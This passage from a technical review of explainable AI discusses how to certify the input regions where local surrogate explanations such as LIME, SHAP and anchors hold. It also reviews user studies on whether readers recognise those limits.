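*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) sets the more demanding goal of finding the largest cube, centred on the instance, throughout which the surrogate's error stays below a threshold. Its method, Ecertify, tests a cube by sampling points in it. If none violates the threshold, the method certifies the cube, then doubles the width or moves part of the way towards the smallest width that has failed. Otherwise, it tries a width halfway back to that of the last certified cube. Each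 test samples only the part of the new cube outside the last certified one.

The simplest version samples evenly. A second version picks random centres and samples around them, and a third keeps moving its samples towards the centres where the surrogate did worst. The third is meant for inputs with thousands of features, such as images, where sampling evenly is least likely to find a violation.

For even sampling, the chance of finding a point whose error is within a chosen margin of the worst is at least

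$$1 - e^{-Qs}$$

where Q is the number of samples and s is the share of the sampled region that contains such points. If s is one in a thousand, 10,000 samples will almost certainly find one. If s is one in a million, they will find one only about 1% of the time. Nobody knows s in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same samples. A small pocket of large errors that the samples miss can therefore also be missing from the estimate of how reliable the search was.

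Ecertify was tested on an artificial function with a known correct answer. With 10 features, the cube should extend 0.1 on either side of the instance. With 10,000 samples per test, two of the versions found 0.1 and the third found 0.117 on average. In 10 dimensions, a cube 17% too wide has almost five times the correct volume.

Ecertify also made it possible to compare explanations on real data. LIME's certified cubes were typically much larger than SHAP's, but LIME was often less accurate at the instance being explained. For one applicant in a credit dataset, LIME's error at the instance exceeded the threshold, so Ecertify certified a region for SHAP but not for LIME.

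The threshold in the main experiments allowed errors of up to 0.25. For the applicant whose score is 0.74, a surrogate could give anything from 0.49 to 0.99 and still pass.

These regions can be used to apply one explanation to several people. On the credit data, Dhurandhar and colleagues needed less than 20% of the model runs that separate LIME explanations would have taken. But they counted an applicant as covered if the top 60% of her features, as ranked by LIME, fell within the region, even if the others didn't. Most applicants covered this way met the error threshold, but the certificate doesn't apply to anyone with a feature outside the region.

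A proof can replace the sampling if there is a known limit L on how fast f can change with distance. Let w be the surrogate's weights and t the largest acceptable error. If the surrogate is exact at the instance, its error is below t everywhere within the radius

$$r = \frac{t}{\lVert w \rVert + L}$$

With t = 0.1, a weight vector of length 0.5 and L = 1.5, the radius is 0.05. It is small because the proof covers the worst case, in which f and the surrogate change in opposite directions at their maximum rates.

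More recent methods still do not certify the regions they state. The error that Shrestha and colleagues report for HF-LIME within a set radius is an average, so it only weakly limits the failure rate. If the root mean squared error is 0.05, for example, up to a quarter of the test points could have an error of 0.1 or more. The 2026 bound on relevance error from Koriche and colleagues also limits an average, not the error at each input.

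### Exact regions in ReLU networks

Someone with access to a neural network's weights may be able to calculate the exact region where a linear explanation holds. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs.

Two networks with one neuron each show how this works. Their inputs u and v lie between 0 and 1:

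$$f_{\text{AND}} = \max(0,\; u+v-1), \qquad f_{\text{OR}} = 1-\max(0,\; 1-u-v)$$

When both inputs are 1, the AND network's neuron is on and the exact weights are 1 and 1, while the OR network's neuron is off and the exact weights are 0 and 0. In both cases, the weights hold wherever u + v is at least 1, which is half of all possible inputs, and no sampling is needed. But the OR weights don't show the joint effect of the two inputs.

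*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduces OpenBox, a method that computes a linear explanation of a deep network and the region where it holds. OpenBox runs the instance through the network and records which neurons are on. It then multiplies the weights of successive layers, with zeros for the neurons that are off, to get one weight per feature. Each neuron stays on or off as long as up to two linear inequalities hold, and the inequalities for all the neurons together define the region. The weights are exact for the network's class scores before it converts them into probabilities.

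The region may be very small. Chu and colleagues trained networks with only ten hidden neurons to tell apart two kinds of clothing in small pictures. For about half of the test pictures, the most similar other picture had different weights and so was outside the region. LIME's explanations of neighbouring pictures differed even more. For ordinary networks with one hidden layer, *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) found the regions too small for any meaningful guarantee about how the classifier responds to small changes.

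The calculated region can be smaller than the region where the weights hold, because different patterns of active neurons sometimes produce the same linear function. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) gives the example of a layer in which every neuron is off. But it shows that the number of distinct linear functions is usually close to the number of patterns, so merging patterns that share a function would not help much.

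Training can make the regions larger. *Provable Robustness* adds a penalty when a training example is too close to the edge of its region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) calculates the exact distance from an input to that edge and trains networks to increase it. Chu and colleagues required the network's weights to be sparse and non-negative. In the easier of their two image tasks, this cut the number of linear functions in use from 78 to 3 and left test accuracy at 99.9%. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) measures how densely the regions are packed where the data lie, and proves that the density is lower in networks that learn low-dimensional features. These results help someone who is still training a network, but not an applicant who wants an explanation from a model already in use.

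### How much a certificate guarantees

A sampled certificate holds for the distribution that produced the samples. The purity of a guarantee region is a share of the box's volume, not of the people inside it. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, from the application form and from a payslip, and scales both figures to run from 0 to 1. If the surrogate is wrong only where the two figures differ by less than 0.005, its errors cover about 1% of the square, and the box could pass with 99% purity. But for honest applicants the two figures nearly always agree, so the surrogate would be wrong for almost all of them.

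A sampled certificate also limits only how often the surrogate fails, so in a box with 99% purity, the unfaithful 1% may contain errors of any size. Günther and colleagues argue that imperfect anchors are uninformative about deep trees, and the same argument applies to such a box. The exact regions of ReLU networks and the radius based on L cover the worst case, but they require knowing more about f than its outputs.

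Most of these certificates cover the surrogate's outputs, not its weights. Suppose f rises by 0.002 for each point of credit score, while the surrogate falls by 0.002 per point and is exact at the applicant's score of 672. The two differ by at most 0.1 between 647 and 697, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the surrogate would get a certificate for that range even though its weight has the wrong sign. A narrow box with a generous tolerance is therefore weak evidence about the direction of an effect. The exact regions of ReLU networks avoid this problem because they certify the weights themselves.

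A certificate can only limit a linear surrogate to a region where leaving out interactions does little harm. But the sampling methods just compare outputs, so they can certify surrogates that include interactions. Havasi and colleagues also tested decision trees with up to three successive splits. When the black-box model was a random forest, the trees' boxes were larger on average than those of the linear surrogates on all five real datasets. The advantage was less consistent when the model was a neural network.

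## Whether readers can tell where an explanation applies

The case for anchors and certified regions depends on the claim that readers will apply an explanation to inputs it doesn't fit if they aren't shown where it holds. Researchers have tested this by having people, or simple programs that stand in for them, predict a model's output on new inputs using explanations of its other predictions.

### Simulated readers

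Ribeiro and colleagues used only simulated readers in the 2016 workshop paper that criticised LIME's unclear coverage. They trained boosted trees to predict income from census data and, separately, to predict whether a hospital patient would return within 30 days, later or never. A simulated reader received one explanation and used it on new cases. An anchor covered the cases that met its conditions, while a LIME explanation covered every case within a set distance of the instance it explained. The researchers tried a range of distances.

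Applying a LIME explanation over a longer distance covers more cases but makes its predictions less accurate. Anchors were more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. LIME did particularly badly on the hospital data, where distance is a poorer guide to similarity because there are more features. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that both tasks suited rules. Two anchors covered 65% of the income data and 81% of the hospital data with high precision.

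In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger simulation with three datasets (income, recidivism and Lending Club loans) and three models for each. One simulated reader naively applied LIME's weights to every new case. Another made a prediction only when the surrogate's probability for it exceeded a threshold. The researchers tuned this threshold on the test set, separately for each dataset and model, until the reader was as precise as one who used anchors. All figures in the table are percentages:

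| Dataset and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, LIME everywhere | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
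| Recidivism, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Lending, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Lending, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The naive reader, who made a prediction for every case, had a precision of 65.7% to 81.0%. The reader with an anchor had a precision of 93.4% to 99.7% but made no prediction for at least 71% of cases. On the income data, the weights from one person's explanation gave the right answer for about 80% of the other people. That is fairly good for an explanation of a single prediction, and it fits the earlier finding that LIME's default neighbourhood for tables is close to the whole range of the data.

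With the tuned threshold, LIME had wider coverage in five of the nine rows and anchors in four. LIME's weights therefore contain enough information to compete with anchors if the reader knows when to use them. A real reader would not know, because the thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed greatly between models trained on the same data. Cut-offs based on distance from the instance did strictly worse, so even a careful reader who used LIME only for similar cases would have chosen the wrong test.

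A single anchor usually covers few cases, but a well-chosen set can cover many more. For the boosted trees on the recidivism data, one anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors, which the researchers selected to cover as many different cases as possible, covered about 50%. With sets selected this way, anchors covered more cases than LIME at the same precision.

### The 2018 study with students

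Ribeiro and colleagues then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and recidivism data, each student looked through ten predictions without explanations and predicted the model's output for ten new people. The students made predictions again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. Each student used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other.

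The remaining tasks involved a model that answers questions about a picture. The students predicted its answers to 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 afterwards. They saw LIME explanations for one picture and anchors for the other. The LIME explanations had at most five terms, and the anchors had one to five conditions.

The instructions were to make a prediction only when very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Perceived coverage is therefore the share of questions that students chose to answer. The table gives it and precision as percentages:

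| Task and number of explanations | Precision, none | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchors | Perceived coverage, none | Perceived coverage, LIME | Perceived coverage, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Income, two | 54.8 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Recidivism, one | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 63.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Recidivism, two | 83.1 | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 45.4 |
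| Picture 1, one | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 39.8 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Picture 2, one | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

The results for the first picture most clearly support the complaint about coverage. After seeing a LIME explanation, students were willing to answer 71.5% of the questions, up from 39.8%, but their precision fell from 61.5% to 57.5%.

Two rows don't fit this pattern. After one explanation on the recidivism data, students with LIME were as precise as students with anchors and answered more than twice as many questions. After two explanations on the income data, students with LIME were slightly more precise (89.9% to 87.4%) and had much higher perceived coverage. When students saw a second LIME explanation, their precision rose by about 22 points on the income data and fell by about 25 on the recidivism data. Precision with anchors changed less, although it fell from 100%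 to 87.4% on the income data after the second rule. Some students may have started guessing about people who met neither rule, but the study did not test this.

These differences come from few answers. In the income and recidivism rows, the coverage figures are consistent with 130 questions per method, ten for each of 13 students. The 97.8% for anchors on the recidivism data would then come from about 32 answers, so one more mistake would have lowered it by roughly three points.

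### Fewer mistakes and fewer answers

Precision counts only the questions that students chose to answer. Multiplying it by perceived coverage gives a rough estimate of how many correct and incorrect predictions they made per 100 questions:

| Task and number of explanations | LIME, correct | LIME, incorrect | Anchors, correct | Anchors, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 61 | 28 | 43 | 0 |
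| Income, two | 71 | 8 | 54 | 8 |
| Recidivism, one | 54 | 1 | 24 | 1 |
| Recidivism, two | 46 | 17 | 43 | 2 |
| Picture 1, one | 41 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| Picture 2, one | 41 | 13 | 27 | 0 |

Students with LIME made more correct predictions in every row. If each mistake cancels one correct prediction, LIME scores higher in three rows and anchors score higher in the other three. Anchors are clearly better when a confident mistake does much more harm than an "I don't know". That may well be the case for a lender checking whether a model is safe to use, but it may not be for someone who wants a general idea of how the model behaves. On the recidivism data, students without any explanation predicted about 53 outputs in 100 correctly and about 11 incorrectly. Students with one anchor predicted less than half as many correctly.

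Anchors were also quicker to use. On the income data, students took an average of 13 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 28.5 seconds with one LIME explanation. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but did better with anchors.

The study has several weaknesses. It was small, the students who took part all knew some machine learning, and the researchers were testing their own method. The students always began without explanations, so practice may account for some of their later improvement, though this doesn't affect the comparison between LIME and anchors. To keep the display manageable, the researchers cut the picture model's 1,000 possible answers to the five most common, which also made guessing easier.

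Small samples are common in this field. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies and found that most gave no reason for their sample size. Most still drew conclusions about people far beyond their samples.

The task also suited rules. An anchor gives the predicted label, while a reader of LIME has to add up weights. The students were not scored on knowing how strongly each feature affects the output, so a different task might have favoured LIME. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an earlier study in which people used sets of rules to predict a system's decisions quickly and accurately. With the same rules, they were slower and less accurate on a counterfactual task, which they also found harder.

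### When readers have to answer

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed the "I don't know" option, because measuring precision only on the questions participants chose to answer favours very narrow explanations. They also balanced the questions so that the model was right on half of them, because in the 2018 study a student could often predict the model's output by working out the true answer.

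The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one kind of test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other kind, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an altered version, once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with it.

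The table combines both kinds of test. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Data | Accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME | Change with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (table) | 70.7% | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Film reviews (text) | 62.7% | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant (p = 0.014). Even this result needs some caution because Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets. If none of the ten combinations had any effect, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value that low. The result also doesn't show that LIME is better than anchors, because the gap of about six points between them is well within the margin of error.

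Still, anchors did not show the advantage they had in 2018. One likely reason is that students now had to answer even when the anchor didn't apply. For example, the model classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for a version that began "A teary film" and contained two other changes. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave them no reason to expect the model's negative prediction.

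LIME did no better on this example. It listed five words with weights below 0.04 and a constant of 0.91. Three of the five words had changed in the new sentence, and their small weights suggested that the changes would make little difference, which gave readers a reason to be confident in the wrong answer. Readers of the anchor could at least see that it didn't cover the new sentence. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct.

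The students also saw numbers that LIME's usual bar chart leaves out, including the constant, the sum of the weights and the surrogate's output. Some of LIME's gain may have come from these extra numbers.

Students rated LIME above anchors on both datasets (5.4 to 5.0 out of 7 for income, 4.8 to 3.9 for reviews), whereas most students in the 2018 poll had preferred anchors. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions, so neither preference is good evidence of which method works. Combining LIME and anchors with two other kinds of explanation didn't clearly help either, raising accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points.

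*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the comparison with a trained program in place of the students. After 16 training examples, the program predicted 94.2% of outputs correctly with LIME, 89.2% with anchors and 82.3% with neither. The order matches the human results, but the program received an explanation of the same input whose output it had to predict. Such an explanation can reveal the output, as Hase and Bansal had warned, so these figures don't show how well either method helps predict outputs for new inputs.

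### What readers assume about other cases

People often look at single explanations to learn about a model in general. *ExSum* (2022) argues that this is the main reason explanations are useful. For example, after seeing that a few strongly emotional words had large weights, people conclude that all such words do. On this view, applying an explanation beyond its instance is not in itself a mistake. But readers need some way to check the conclusion.

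Several studies suggest that readers overestimate how much they have learned from explanations. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training 16 loan requests, with a model's risk estimate for each and SHAP values as coloured shading. They observed 40 people directly and tested another 107 online. Participants felt they understood the model less well once they had to answer questions about it.

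Chromik and colleagues suspect that hidden interactions contribute to this false confidence, because a reader who has seen a feature's effect on a few loans may think they know its effect on all loans.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports a similar gap in preliminary results. Test scores showed that people who saw Shapley explanations overestimated how well they could generalise from them. People who saw a transparent model rated their ability to generalise much higher and also scored much higher on the test.

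Readers can make these misjudgements even when the explanation is accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) explained logistic regressions and decision trees, whose workings are fully visible, so every explanation was correct. Their 200 participants judged statements about four kinds of explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. One kind was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. It resembles LIME's chart, but LIME's describes a single prediction.

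With that chart, 68% of participants correctly judged a statement that they could check against it. They did much worse on statements that the chart didn't give enough information to judge, such as the claim that increasing two features would raise the predicted risk. Even with the type of explanation that produced the best result on these statements, only 39% of participants recognised that they couldn't tell, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. With the bar chart, participants who wrongly thought they could tell were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

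### Telling readers about the limits

A warning about an explanation's limits might prevent some of these mistakes. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested this in *Explanation Navigator*, using a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They first interviewed nine people without machine-learning training. One explanation used curves to show how one applicant's score would change as each feature varied, and all nine people assumed that the trends would also hold for other applicants. Showing three kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably correct such beliefs, and some people treated any apparent agreement between the explanations as confirmation.

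The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people. Each saw either SHAP bars or the curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note on its meaning. Another could question a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer a question and why. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that could answer it. Everyone then took a test on two new applicants without the chatbot. Six of the ten questions had "cannot tell from this explanation" as the correct answer, including questions about whether a pattern held for other applicants. The table shows how often participants recognised these six:

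| Help before the test | SHAP bars | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbot groups may partly have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, because they asked about 12 questions each and the explanation on display left more than three-quarters of them unanswered. But choosing it out of habit would have lowered their scores on the questions that the explanation did answer, and with SHAP bars those scores rose from 67.6% to about 80% in both chatbot groups.

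The improvement was large, but even with the most help, participants missed about a third of the unanswerable questions about SHAP bars. Stating the limits alone also made people rate the SHAP explanation as less detailed, which could discourage a company from stating them.

The chatbot warned readers about kinds of question but didn't identify the region of inputs where an explanation holds. A loan officer who learns that she can't use one applicant's bars to determine what would happen to others will make fewer mistakes, but she will also stop using the bars for applicants to whom they do apply.
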